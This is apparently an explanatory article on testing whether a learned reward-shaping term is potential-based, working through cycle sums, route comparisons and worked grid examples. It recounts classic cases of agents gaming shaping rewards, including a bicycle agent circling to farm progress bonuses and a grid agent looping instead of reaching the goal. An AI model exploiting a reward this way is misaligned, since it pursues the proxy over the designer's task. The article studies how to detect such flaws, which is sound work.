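# Testing whether a learned shaping term is potential-based: cycle sums, reward canonicalization and training comparisons

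## Shaping terms, potentials and what a test must decide

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns, by trial and error, which actions bring it the most reward. The usual model of its task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule (the *dynamics*) that gives the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. Each transition carries a reward R(s,a,s'). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step the agent has to wait for it. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 the step after that. The *return* of a run is the sum of its discounted rewards. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. A task can have several optimal policies.

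A reward can define a task well and still be hard to learn from. A robot that receives 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise may wander for a long time before it earns any reward. Designers therefore often add a second reward that gives hints along the way, which is called reward shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes an agent that trains on R + F, where R is the base reward and F(s,a,s') is the shaping term, but is still judged by R alone.

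An agent can learn to collect the shaping reward instead of completing the task. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it could collect the reward for progress again on every lap. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a similar problem with a soccer robot that earns a bonus for getting the ball. The robot touches the ball over and over and never tries to score.

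### The potential-based form

One form of shaping term cannot cause this. Assign a real number Φ(s) to every state and call Φ a potential. The term F is *potential-based* when some Φ gives

F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

on every transition considered. A potential is usually a guess at how promising a state is. In the grid world that Klassen takes from the original 1999 experiments, each step costs 1 and an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 (otherwise the agent moves in a random direction). The potential there is minus the grid distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, which roughly estimates the reward still to come. If Φ happened to equal the true optimal value of each state, the optimal values in the shaped task would all be zero and there would be little left to learn.

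The action a does not appear on the right-hand side, so F is not potential-based if it differs between two actions that lead from s to the same s'.

The reason the form is safe is a cancellation. Let the agent pass through states s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on. The shaping reward on step t counts with weight γ^t, so the discounted total begins

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1)] + [γ³Φ(s_3) − γ²Φ(s_2)] + …

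Each positive part cancels against the negative part of the next bracket. After T steps only the two ends of this *telescoping* sum remain:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

When γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first of these shrinks to zero as the run goes on, and the total tends to −Φ(s_0). No policy has any influence over where it starts. Shaping therefore shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking alone. (Episodes that end, and potentials that change during learning, need extra conditions.)

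Klassen's slides prove the same result one state at a time. Let Q(s,a) be the best return available after taking action a in state s under R, and Q'(s,a) the same quantity under R + F. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the standard recursive equation for Q turns it into the equation for Q', so Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s). The values of all actions in a given state shift by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The identity also holds for the values of any fixed policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

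### The theorem of 1999, in both directions

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that the potential-based form is sufficient for policy invariance, meaning that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the MDP, the form is necessary. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) state in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that for any F that lacks this form, there are some base reward and dynamics under which the shaped and original tasks have no optimal policy in common.

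The word "some" matters here. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) read the 1999 converse as a result for a designer who knows nothing about the dynamics, and they extend it to certain kinds of partial knowledge. Bahrpeyma warns against the common misreading that every useful shaping term must be potential-based. Other terms can be safe in particular settings, but they lack a guarantee that covers all dynamics.

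The converse also ranges over base rewards, which is easier to overlook. Suppose F is an exact copy of R. The shaped reward is then 2R, and doubling a reward changes no optimal policy under any dynamics, even though R is not in general a discounted difference of potentials. If F stays the same but the base reward becomes −R/2, the shaped reward is +R/2, which ranks policies in the opposite order from the base reward. A learned term that mostly duplicates the base reward can therefore fail a test for the potential-based form while doing no harm on the task it was learned on.

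### A three-state example

We can check all this by hand on a small example. It has three states A, B and C with potentials 0, 1 and 2, a discount factor of 0.9, and five possible transitions: A→A, A→B, B→A, B→C and C→A. Its *transition graph* has the states as nodes and the transitions as arrows. The table gives the correct potential-based term and a faulty one, Φ(s') − Φ(s), which omits the discount factor.

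| Transition | Correct term, γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | Faulty term, Φ(s') − Φ(s) | Faulty minus correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A→B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B→A | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B→C | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| C→A | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Parr remarks that in practice people sometimes skip the discount. The mistake is hard to see because three of the five values agree and the other two are close. The last column equals (1 − γ)Φ(s'), a tenth of the potential of the state the agent enters. The faulty term is therefore the correct term plus a small reward for every visit to a high-potential state, and that extra reward does not cancel along a route.

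The faulty term is not potential-based with respect to any other potential Ψ either. The transition A→A requires 0.9Ψ(A) − Ψ(A) = 0, so Ψ(A) must be 0. Then A→B requires 0.9Ψ(B) = 1, or Ψ(B) ≈ 1.11, but B→A requires Ψ(B) = 1.

### Learned potentials and learned terms

"Learned shaping" covers two situations that call for different amounts of suspicion. In the first, a system learns Φ, and the program computes F from it by the formula. Φ may come from the agent's own running estimates of state values or, in recent work that Bahrpeyma reviews, from a vision-language model's preferences between trajectories. F then has the potential-based form even if the learned Φ is poor. A bad potential can slow learning or waste exploration, but Parr notes that the damage is limited because the optimal policy does not change. The remaining risks are in the code or the setting. The programmer may drop the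 discount, as in the table, or use a different γ from the learner's, so a test on such a system is mainly a check for bugs.

In the other situation, the system learns F itself, or a person or a language model writes it. For example, a neural network may output a number for each transition, or the designer may add a bonus for novelty. Training does not push such a network's output towards a discounted difference of potentials unless someone builds that in. Bahrpeyma notes that exploration bonuses are not naturally potential-based, and that people have commonly used them even though they are known to be able to change the optimal policy. A test is useful here, and we should probably expect the term to fail it at least slightly, so the size of the failure matters as much as whether there is one.

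### What exactly is in question

A test must decide whether some function Φ satisfies F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) on every transition in a given set, where F is the shaping term and γ is the learner's discount factor.

Φ can be any potential, so comparing F only with the one the designer had in mind can wrongly suggest that F is not potential-based. Suppose someone adds 0.1 to every entry of the correct column. The result no longer matches the potentials 0, 1 and 2, but it matches −1, 0 and 1 exactly. Gleave and colleagues point out that when γ is below 1, a constant bonus c on every transition is itself potential-based, with the constant potential c/(γ − 1).

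The test must use the same discount factor as the learner. With γ = 1, the term in the faulty column would pass, because Φ(s') − Φ(s) is then the correct form.

Whether a shaping term counts as potential-based also depends on which transitions are considered. The faulty term is potential-based at γ = 0.9 if only A→A, A→B and B→C are included, with potentials of 0 for A, about 1.11 for B and about 2.35 for C. The fault appears only on the transitions back to A. "The transitions that matter" are therefore those the agent might make, in training or later in use, and a test that covers only some of them supports a conclusion about only those.

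A designer may care about a weaker condition, whether F is harmless in one given environment with one given base reward. In the example, the faulty term is harmless for some base rewards and harmful for others. Suppose the agent can choose freely among the available transitions, and the base reward is r for staying at A and 0 for everything else. Staying at A forever returns r/(1 − 0.9), or 10r, with no contribution from the faulty term. Going round A→B→C→A earns 1 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.81 × 2 = 0.28 of faulty shaping per lap, which comes to about 1.03 over an endless run. With r = 1 the agent compares 10 with 1.03 and stays at A, as it should. From B it also still goes straight back to A. With r = 0.05 it compares 0.5 with 1.03 and circles forever. Under the correct term the endless circuit returns 0, so staying at A is better for any positive r.

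So the same F, on the same graph, is harmless with one base reward but very damaging with another. A change of dynamics can have a similar effect. Gleave and colleagues imagine a learned reward that ranks the user's favourite outcome correctly but swaps the second and third choices. The agent behaves perfectly until the favourite becomes unreachable, and then it pursues the user's third choice. By contrast, in an environment where the next state is random whatever the agent does, a term that depends only on states cannot influence any choice.

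*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) addresses the weaker question by characterising the full set of reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies of each particular task, including potential shaping. Answering this question requires knowing R and the dynamics, and the answer no longer applies if either changes, whereas answering the stronger question requires only F, γ and the transitions.

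Some tests of the stronger question sum F around closed routes in the graph, or compare its sums along two routes of equal length between the same states. Others fit a potential to F and measure the residual. Still others canonicalize F, which maps all rewards that differ only by potential shaping to a single representative, and then compute a distance, such as the EPIC distance of Gleave and colleagues. Training an agent with and without F is the most familiar check, and it bears on the weaker question.

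## Summing the shaping term around cycles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a bicycle agent that rode in circles, and the oldest of these tests grew out of that example. The agent would have gained nothing by circling if every closed route had earned a total of zero shaping reward.

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reproduced the failure on a 20 × 20 grid. The agent started in the top left corner and the goal was in the bottom right. Every move right or down earned a bonus of 1, and moves left or up earned nothing. Over 100 episodes the agent got worse at reaching the goal, because it had found a loop that kept earning the bonus. Stepping right and then back left earns 1 every two moves. With their discount factor of 0.99, repeating this forever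 is worth 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50. If the goal reward is much smaller than that, the agent has no reason to finish.

### The undiscounted test

Klassen's slides on Ng and colleagues use a toy bicycle track, without discounting, to show how potentials remove the incentive to cycle. Four positions lead to a goal. Each move along the track has a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal has a reward of 100. A designer adds 3 for every forward move. One step forward and one step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can always increase its total by making another round trip before it finishes. The slides then assign the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and the goal a potential of 9. A forward move between positions still gains 3, but a backward move now loses 3, so the round trip has a total reward of −2, as it did before shaping.

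Parr states the general condition that, for γ = 1, the values of F must add up to zero along any sequence of transitions that returns to its first state. This total is the *plain cycle sum*. A potential-based term always meets the condition because, at γ = 1, its sum telescopes to the potential at the last state minus the potential at the first, and in a cycle these are the same state.

The converse also holds if the agent can get from every state to every other. Suppose all plain cycle sums are zero. Pick any state as the start, give it potential 0, and let Φ(s) be the sum of F along some route from the start to s. To check that the choice of route makes no difference, let P and P' be two routes to s, and let Q be a route from s back to the start. P followed by Q and P' followed by Q are both cycles, so both sum to zero, and P and P' therefore have the same sum. Extending a route to s by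 a transition from s to s' adds F(s,a,s') to the sum, so Φ(s') = Φ(s) + F(s,a,s'), which is the potential-based form at γ = 1.

Summing around cycles also detects a shaping term that depends on the action. If two actions lead from s to the same s' with different values of F, two cycles that differ only in that action have different sums, so at least one sum is not zero.

A large graph can have a huge number of cycles, but the test doesn't require listing them all. With N states, N − 1 transitions are enough to build the potential, and each remaining transition provides one check. The faulty term from the three-state example has values Φ(s') − Φ(s). If A has potential 0, the value 1 for A→B gives B potential 1, and the value 1 for B→C gives C potential 2. The other three transitions should then have the values 0 for A→A, −1 for B→A and −2 for C→A. They do, so the term is potential-based at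 γ = 1.

### Why the plain sum misleads below γ = 1

The learner in the example has γ = 0.9, and here the plain sum gives the wrong verdict on both terms. Add up a correct term around a cycle. Every state on the cycle appears once as the state the agent enters, which contributes γΦ, and once as the state it leaves, which contributes −Φ. The plain sum is therefore

−(1 − γ) × (the sum of Φ over the states on the cycle).

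For A→B→C→A, the plain sum is −0.1 × (0 + 1 + 2) = −0.3, which matches the sum of the individual values, 0.9 + 0.8 − 2. The faulty term gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. A test that required the plain sum to be zero would therefore reject the correct term and accept the faulty one.

The value −0.3 has no significance of its own either. Subtracting 1 from all three potentials changes the plain sum of the correct term to 0, and subtracting 10 instead changes it to +2.7. All of these terms are potential-based at γ = 0.9.

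Plain sums are still useful for diagnosis. If they are zero on every cycle even though the learner discounts, the construction above gives some Ψ with F = Ψ(s') − Ψ(s), and the most likely explanation is that the programmer left out the discount.

### The discounted test

The right sum uses the same weights as the learner. Start at a state s, go round a cycle of n steps, and multiply the value of F on step t by γ^t, counting from t = 0. The terms telescope as they do along any route, and since the last state is again s, the *discounted cycle sum* of a potential-based term is

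γ^n Φ(s) − Φ(s) = −(1 − γ^n)Φ(s).

The discounted sum around a cycle is generally not zero, and it depends on the cycle's length n and the state s where we start. Dividing the sum by 1 − γ^n gives −Φ(s) for every cycle through s, so the test is whether these quotients agree. Each quotient is also the total discounted shaping reward of an agent that starts from s and repeats the cycle forever, so a potential-based term gives all such agents the same total.

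These are the results for the three simplest cycles from A, at γ = 0.9:

| Cycle from A | Plain sum, correct term | Plain sum, faulty term | Discounted sum ÷ (1 − γ^n), correct term | Discounted sum ÷ (1 − γ^n), faulty term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A→B→A | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1/0.19 = 0.526 |
| A→B→C→A | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.28/0.271 = 1.033 |

The correct term gives zeros in the fourth column only because A has potential 0. When the cycles start from B, the two-step and three-step cycles both give −1, which is minus the potential of B. The faulty term gives −0.526 and 0.037 from B, so it fails there as well.

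The faulty term exceeds the correct one by (1 − γ)Φ(s') per transition. The discounted sum of this excess around a cycle of n transitions, divided by 1 − γ^n, is a weighted average of the potentials of the states the agent enters, with slightly more weight on the early ones. An agent whose shaping term lacks the discount therefore receives a bonus for staying in a loop with high average potential. The self-loop at A has average potential 0, while the states on the long loop average about 1.

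Agreement at a single state A proves that F is potential-based, provided that the agent can reach every state from A and return, and that the closed routes include those that visit a state more than once. Let v be the common result at A, and set Φ(A) = −v. For any other state s, take a route of m steps from s to A, call its discounted sum D, and set Φ(s) = γ^m Φ(A) − D. Any two routes from s to A give the same Φ(s), because adding each to the same route from A to s forms two closed routes, whose results agree by assumption. Now put the transition from s to s' in front of a route from s' to A. The discounted sum changes from D' to F + γD', so Φ(s) = γΦ(s') − F, which rearranges to the potential-based form F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

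The test is quicker where the agent can stay in place. A correct term gives −(1 − γ)Φ(s) for staying at s, so we can calculate the potential from each self-loop and then check the other transitions. A term without the discount gives 0 for staying in any state. If it were potential-based, every potential would be 0, which would make F 0 on every transition. A single nonzero value therefore shows that it isn't potential-based.

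The test is harder to apply when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99 the divisor for a three-step cycle is about 0.03, so an error of 0.01 in the summed outputs of a neural network becomes an error of 0.34 in the result. The fault is also harder to spot in a single lap, because the long loop yields only about 0.03 of faulty shaping per lap at γ = 0.99, compared with 0.28 at γ = 0.9, although the total over endless laps is still about 1. Longer cycles have larger divisors but accumulate more of the network's errors. A formula in code can reasonably be required to agree exactly, but a learned F needs a tolerance, and choosing one raises the separate problem of measuring the size of the remainder.

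### One cycle alone can never fail

The discounted test always compares cycles, because a faulty term can look potential-based on a single cycle. For example, the faulty term has the values 1, 1 and −2 on the transitions A→B, B→C and C→A. At γ = 0.9, potentials of −1.033 for A, −0.037 for B and 1.070 for C reproduce all three values up to rounding.

When γ lies strictly between 0 and 1, some potential fits any values of the shaping term on a single cycle. A cycle of n different states has n transitions, which give n equations in n unknown potentials. Going round the cycle once shows that Φ(s) equals minus the discounted sum of the shaping term divided by 1 − γ^n. This divisor is never zero, so Φ(s) always has a solution, and the other potentials follow one at a time. At γ = 1 the divisor is zero and a potential exists only if the sum is also zero, so a single cycle can fail the undiscounted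 test.

An agent that can only go round one loop has no choices, so no shaping term can make it choose badly. Even the bicycle's lap, with its positive shaping total, does harm only because the agent could do something else, such as ride on to the goal.

Adding a constant to the potential leaves F unchanged at γ = 1 but changes it under discounting. A graph with N states and E transitions, in which every state can reach every other, therefore has E − N independent checks under discounting, compared with E − N + 1 at γ = 1. The running example has five transitions and three states, so it has two checks, which are the table's two comparisons between the self-loop and the longer cycles.

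### Does potential-based shaping give no reward round a cycle?

Bahrpeyma points out that individual transitions on a cycle may carry positive shaping reward, contrary to a common summary of the theory, but that the telescoping prevents a policy from raising its shaped return by looping.

The total for a lap need not be zero either. Subtracting 10 from the potentials in the example gives A, B and C potentials of −10, −9 and −8. The correct term is then 1.9 for A→B, 1.8 for B→C and −1 for C→A, so one lap earns a discounted total of 2.71. Going round the loop is no better than waiting at A, even though the total is positive, as it was in the bicycle's mistake. The agent earns 1 per step for staying at A, and three steps of that also come to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

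The popular version is correct at γ = 1, and for discounted sums it is also correct when the cycle starts at a state with potential zero. Otherwise, it can lead a designer to reject a correct shaping term or accept an incorrect one. A common choice of potential is minus the distance to the goal, which is negative everywhere except at the goal. A designer who logs the shaping reward will then see a positive total on every lap that avoids the goal, and may change a term that was already correct. Another designer may be reassured by plain totals of exactly zero, which actually result from leaving the discount factor out of the shaping term.

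### When the plain test is the right one

Some learners do not discount rewards and instead judge a policy by its average reward per step over a very long run. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (Dai and Walter, 2019) studies shaping in this setting, where the potential-based term is Φ(s') − Φ(s), the same term that was faulty at γ = 0.9. Over T steps it adds Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) to the total reward, so its effect on the average per step vanishes as T grows.

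Dai and Walter emphasize that potential-based shaping leaves the expected total reward along a loop unchanged, and write that this was its original motivation. They split a loop into the part from s to s' and the part back to s. Shaping raises the expected reward on the first part by Φ(s') − Φ(s) and lowers it on the second by the same amount.

Dai and Walter use this to bound how much shaping can help. For each ordered pair of states, they take the expected reward, relative to the maximum possible, that an agent must forgo to travel from the first to the second. The largest of these values appears in a bound on how much reward certain learning algorithms lose while they learn. Shaping can reduce the forgone reward in one direction only by increasing it in the other by the same amount, so the larger of the two values cannot fall below half their sum. They conclude that, in a large class of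 tasks, shaping can at best halve the largest value and at worst double it.

A constant bonus c on every transition adds c to every policy's average reward, so it doesn't change how policies rank, but its plain sum around an n-step cycle is nc, not zero. We can allow for this by dividing each cycle's plain sum by its number of steps and checking whether all cycles have the same average. If they do, subtracting that average from F leaves a term whose plain sums are all zero. If we multiply the discounted test's results by 1 − γ, that test becomes this one as γ approaches 1.

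### Shaping code written by language models

The discount is also missing in practice. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models, mainly Claude Haiku 4.5, write shaping functions in Python for small grid puzzles and simulated robots, then trained agents with these functions at γ = 0.99. They state that the generated rewards do not enforce the discount correction and therefore carry no guarantee of policy invariance.

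For the robot tasks, their prompts emphasise bonuses for progress measured by distance. There are two natural ways to code such a bonus, and plain cycle sums distinguish them. If the function adds the reduction in distance on every step, and so subtracts when the distance grows, then F = Φ(s') − Φ(s), where Φ is minus the distance. Every plain cycle sum is then zero, and F differs from a potential-based term only in lacking the discount factor on Φ(s'). If the function rewards approach and ignores retreat, any loop that moves towards the target and away again has a positive plain sum, so an agent can collect shaping reward by repeating the loop, as in the bicycle example.

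The first mistake is probably the milder one. It adds (1 − γ)Φ(s') to a correct term, which at γ = 0.99 is a penalty of one hundredth of the remaining distance on every step. In many tasks this penalty pushes the agent in the direction the designer wants. It could do harm where the only route to the target first leads away from it.

Wang and colleagues also mention other components, such as penalties for stagnation, so their results cannot isolate the effect of the discount. Rewards without the guarantee can still help. In DoorKey-8×8, a puzzle in which the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping and 97.6% of the time with code that the model had revised after short trial runs. But in the smaller puzzle LavaGap-S5, the model's first attempt at shaping lowered the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%, though results varied widely between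 runs.

Their setup also allows one-time bonuses, which the cycle test can miss. The generated functions can keep a record during an episode, so they can give a bonus for only the first key pickup. F then depends on the record, so the record has to be part of the state. The first pickup therefore changes the state for the rest of the episode, and no cycle can contain it. As a result, every cycle sum may pass the test, whatever the size of the bonus. Wang and colleagues note that a one-time bonus prevents repeated collection but can still change which trajectories the agent prefers.

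Parr's version of the bicycle story has the same structure. The designer rewards the agent for keeping its balance, and the agent may go round in circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent earns 1 for every step on which it stays upright. It earns nothing when it falls or afterwards, and it cannot get up. Every cycle of upright states gives 10, so the upright states must all have potential −10. Staying on the ground gives 0, so the fallen state must have potential 0. A potential-based term would then have to give the agent +10 when it falls, but this one gives 0. The discrepancy occurs only on the fall, which is a one-way transition, so to find it we have to compare routes that are not cycles.

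## Comparing routes of equal length between the same states

Comparing two ways of falling shows that the bonus for staying upright is not potential-based. The rider can fall at once and lie on the ground for a step, or ride for one step and then fall. Both routes take two steps from the same upright state to the fallen state, but the first earns 0 and the second earns 1. A potential-based term would give both routes the same total, because its sum telescopes to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), which depends only on the first state, the last state and the number of steps T.

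The same comparison shows that a one-time bonus b for picking up a key is not potential-based, provided that the agent can wait. The agent earns b if it picks up the key and then waits one step, but γb if it waits first. At γ = 0.99 these differ by only 1% of the bonus, but with a potential-based term they would be equal.

### Shaping as a gradient

Jenner and colleagues built a general theory of such comparisons using ideas from vector calculus. In physics, a force field is conservative if the work it does on an object moving between two points does not depend on the path, and such a field is the gradient of a potential. On a transition graph, they define the gradient of Φ as the function that assigns γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to each transition, so a potential-based term is a gradient. The line integral of F along a route is the discounted sum of F over the route's transitions, which is also the return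 of an agent that follows the route with F as its only reward. They extended existing calculus on graphs by adding the discount factor.

F is *conservative* if all infinite routes from the same state have the same discounted sum. This definition assumes that γ is below 1, that F is bounded, and that every state has an outgoing transition, so a final state gets a transition to itself. The discounted cycle test is a special case in which each infinite route repeats one cycle.

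F is conservative exactly when it is potential-based with a bounded potential. Telescoping the discounted sum shows that any such potential-based F is conservative. For the converse, let Φ(s) be minus the discounted sum of F along any infinite route from s. Going from s to s' and continuing from there gives −Φ(s) = F(s,a,s') − γΦ(s'), so F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

A practical test has to use finite routes. Jenner and colleagues call F *finitely conservative* if any two finite routes with the same first state, last state and length have the same discounted sum. The lengths must match because the factor γ^T discounts the last state's potential more on longer routes. In the running example, the correct term gives 0.9 for going straight from A to B, but 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for waiting one step at A first. Unless γ = 1, a test that ignored length would reject almost every correct term.

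### Start with single transitions

The shortest routes have one step, and two of them between the same states can differ only in the action, so the check is whether F(s,a,s') = F(s,a',s'). It makes sense to do this check first because it needs no discount factor or second step. A shaping network that does not take the action as an input passes automatically. A penalty for effort may fail, since an agent pushing against a wall stays where it is whether it pushes gently or hard, but the penalty is larger when it pushes hard.

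A failure here is conclusive regardless of the rest of the graph. If both actions lead from s to s' with certainty and the base reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal. Adding F then makes a policy suboptimal if it reaches s and takes the action with the lower value of F.

### Diamonds and the curl

A *diamond* is a pair of two-step routes with the same first state and the same last state. The *curl* of F on a diamond is the discounted sum along one route minus the discounted sum along the other. If F is potential-based, its curl is zero on every diamond. The running example has two diamonds:

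| Diamond | Routes | Sums for the correct term | Sums for the faulty term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | A→A→A and A→B→A | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0.1 |
| B to A | B→A→A and B→C→A | −1 and −1 | −1 and −0.8 |

For example, on B→C→A, the correct term gives 0.8 − 0.9 × 2 = −1, and the faulty term gives 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8.

We can predict the size of the gaps from the faulty term's excess over the correct one, which is (1 − γ)Φ(s'). Both routes enter the same last state at the same time, so the excess from that step cancels. This leaves a gap of (1 − γ) times the difference between the potentials of the two middle states. The potentials of A and B differ by 1, which gives a gap of 0.1, and those of A and C differ by 2, which gives 0.2. Diamonds whose middle states have very different potentials are therefore best for detecting a missing discount. If the middle states have the same potential, the fault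 does not show.

Ordinary calculus on graphs measures curl around triangles and assumes that reversing an edge flips the sign of its value. Rewards don't follow this convention. For example, the correct shaping term gives 0.9 for A→B and −1 for B→A. A triangle would also compare a one-step route with a two-step route, which is not valid with discounting.

### When zero curl is enough

Jenner and colleagues show in their Theorem 4 that F is conservative if the graph is *diamond-complete* and F has zero curl on every diamond. A graph is diamond-complete if, whenever two transitions leave the same state, the agent can follow each of them with one more step so that both routes end in the same state.

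The proof turns one route into another by swapping one side of a diamond for the other. In the running example, three steps of waiting, A→A→A→A, earn no faulty shaping. Replacing the first two steps, A→A→A, with A→B→A raises the sum by 0.1 and gives the route A→B→A→A. Replacing the last two steps of that route, B→A→A, with B→C→A adds another 0.2, discounted to 0.18 because it comes one step later. The result is the long loop A→B→C→A with a total of 0.28, the amount of faulty shaping per lap. If neither swap had changed the sum, the loop would have earned the same as waiting.

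Two infinite routes may never meet, so n steps of swapping leave a remainder at the far end. The number of terms in this remainder is proportional to n, and each has weight γ^n, so the remainder shrinks to zero as n grows.

The running example is diamond-complete because every state has a transition to A, so A can close every diamond. A graph is also diamond-complete if the agent can undo any move in one step, because any two moves out of s can then return to s.

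Without this condition there may be too few diamonds. Suppose we remove A→A from the example. From B the agent can go to A or C, but A now leads only to B and C leads only to A. No two different two-step routes share both ends, so the faulty term passes, although it still favours the long loop over the short one. The shortest pair of routes that reveals the fault takes four steps from B to A: B→A→B→C→A and B→C→A→B→A. Both use the same four transitions in a different order. The correct term gives −1 for both, while the faulty term gives −0.748 and −0.719. With four transitions and three states there is only one independent check, so this comparison is enough to decide whether a term is potential-based.

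A goal that ends the episode causes the same difficulty, and the comparisons it removes can be the important ones. In the grid of Harutyunyan and colleagues, for example, moves right or down earn a bonus of 1, and γ = 0.99. Away from the walls and the goal, no diamond has a gap above 0.01. Going right and then left earns 1, for instance, while left and then right earns 0.99. Gaps this small make the fault look minor.

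If we now treat the goal as a state that leads only to itself and gives no further reward, entering it from the cell to its left and staying there earns 1 over three steps. Stepping left, coming back and then entering the goal earns 0 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 1.97. The agent therefore gains 0.97 by putting off the goal, which is what it learned to do. This gap doesn't appear in two-step routes, because an agent that steps away from the goal needs two more steps to enter it.

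### From conservative terms to safe ones

Jenner and colleagues call F *optimality-preserving* on a graph if adding it never changes the set of optimal policies, for any base reward and any dynamics that use only transitions in the graph, though not necessarily all of them. Their Theorem 3 states that every conservative term is optimality-preserving, and that the converse holds if the graph has *distinguishing actions*. A graph has these if, whenever the agent might go from s to either of two states, a different action can lead to each. An environment that fits the graph can then let the agent choose which of the two it enters.

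To see why this is necessary, imagine a machine with a single button that turns on a red or a green light at random and then resets. A shaping term that gives a reward of 1 for red and 0 for green is not conservative, but with one button there is only one policy, so the term can't change which policy is optimal. Now add a second button that can also turn on either light. The possible dynamics then include the case where one button always turns on the red light and the other always turns on the green. If the base reward is zero, both buttons are equally good, but the shaping term makes the green button worse.

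The proof of the converse generalises this. When the base reward is zero, every policy is optimal, so an F that preserves optimality must give every policy the same return. For any two infinite routes from the same state, distinguishing actions allow dynamics in which the agent can choose either one, so the two routes must have the same sum.

Ng and colleagues proved the converse in 1999 for a complete graph, in which every action might lead from any state to any state. Designers can usually rule out some of these transitions. In a grid world, for example, they know that the agent cannot jump between distant cells, even if they do not know where the walls are or how reliably the agent moves. The 1999 theorem leaves open whether such knowledge makes other terms safe. Theorem 3 largely answers this question by showing that, with distinguishing actions, ruling out some transitions does not make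 any further terms safe. It does not cover designers who also know the transition probabilities or the base reward.

### Routes that never meet again

On an infinite graph, F can pass every finite comparison and still change what the agent should do. Jenner and colleagues give an example whose states are the integers. From 0 the agent can go to 1 or −1, and it can then only move further from 0. At most one route connects any two states, so there are never two routes to compare, and every action-independent term is finitely conservative.

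Suppose F is 1 for each move right and 0 for each move left. At γ = 0.9, the discounted sum of F is 10 for going right forever and 0 for going left forever. If the base reward is 0.5 for each move left and 0 for each move right, it adds up to 5 for going left forever and 0 for going right, so adding F switches the agent's choice from left to right.

F does have a potential here. It is 0 at 0 and at all negative integers, and 10(1/0.9^n − 1) at each positive integer n, which gives 1.11 at 1 and 2.35 at 2. This potential grows as fast as the discount shrinks, so γ^T Φ(s_T) tends to 10 rather than 0, which is why the guarantee requires a bounded potential.

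Finite comparisons of every length are enough if some state has a transition to itself and the agent can reach every other state from it within a fixed number of steps. Waiting in that state makes routes of different lengths comparable. In the running example, A is such a state, so the agent can wait one step at A before taking the loop A→B→A, which makes it as long as A→B→C→A. The correct term then gives 0 for both loops, and the faulty term gives 0.09 and 0.28.

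A finite graph can have the same weakness as the integers if it splits into branches that never rejoin, for instance because they lead to two different final states. No pair of finite routes then connects what happens in one branch with what happens in the other.

### Running the test

When we can call F as a function, the test goes as follows:

1. Fix the learner's γ and the set of transitions that count as possible.
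2. For every pair of connected states, compare F across the actions that connect them.
3. For every two transitions out of the same state, find a common next state and compute the curl. One diamond for each such pair is enough.
4. If a pair has no common next state, extend both routes by the same number of steps until they meet, or note that they never do. Theorem 4 does not apply in this case, so gaps of zero are weaker evidence.
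5. Compare every gap with the rounding error.

This comparison takes little computation on a small graph. A grid cell with four moves has six pairs of moves, so a 20 × 20 grid requires checking at most 2,400 diamonds. A large state space requires sampling. Two random routes will rarely end in the same state, so it is better to construct pairs that should meet, by taking two actions in both orders or by going out and back in two directions. For longer routes, the tester can run many action sequences of the same length from one saved state and group them by where they end. The comparison works without averaging even in a random environment, because F has a definite value on each transition.

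If the shaping totals of even one pair of routes differ by clearly more than the rounding error, F is not potential-based, whatever the graph. If no pair in a sample differs by that much, the test rules out a violation only for the pairs sampled.

Each curl uses four values of F. If each value is off by at most e, the curl is off by at most 2(1 + γ)e, or just under 4e. The size of e depends on the potentials as well as on F. Numbers stored in 32 bits have about seven significant digits, so with potentials near 1,000, γΦ(s') − Φ(s) can be off by about 0.0001 even when the difference itself is small. A missing discount at γ = 0.99 is still detectable, because it produces a curl of 0.01 when the potentials of the two middle states differ by 1.

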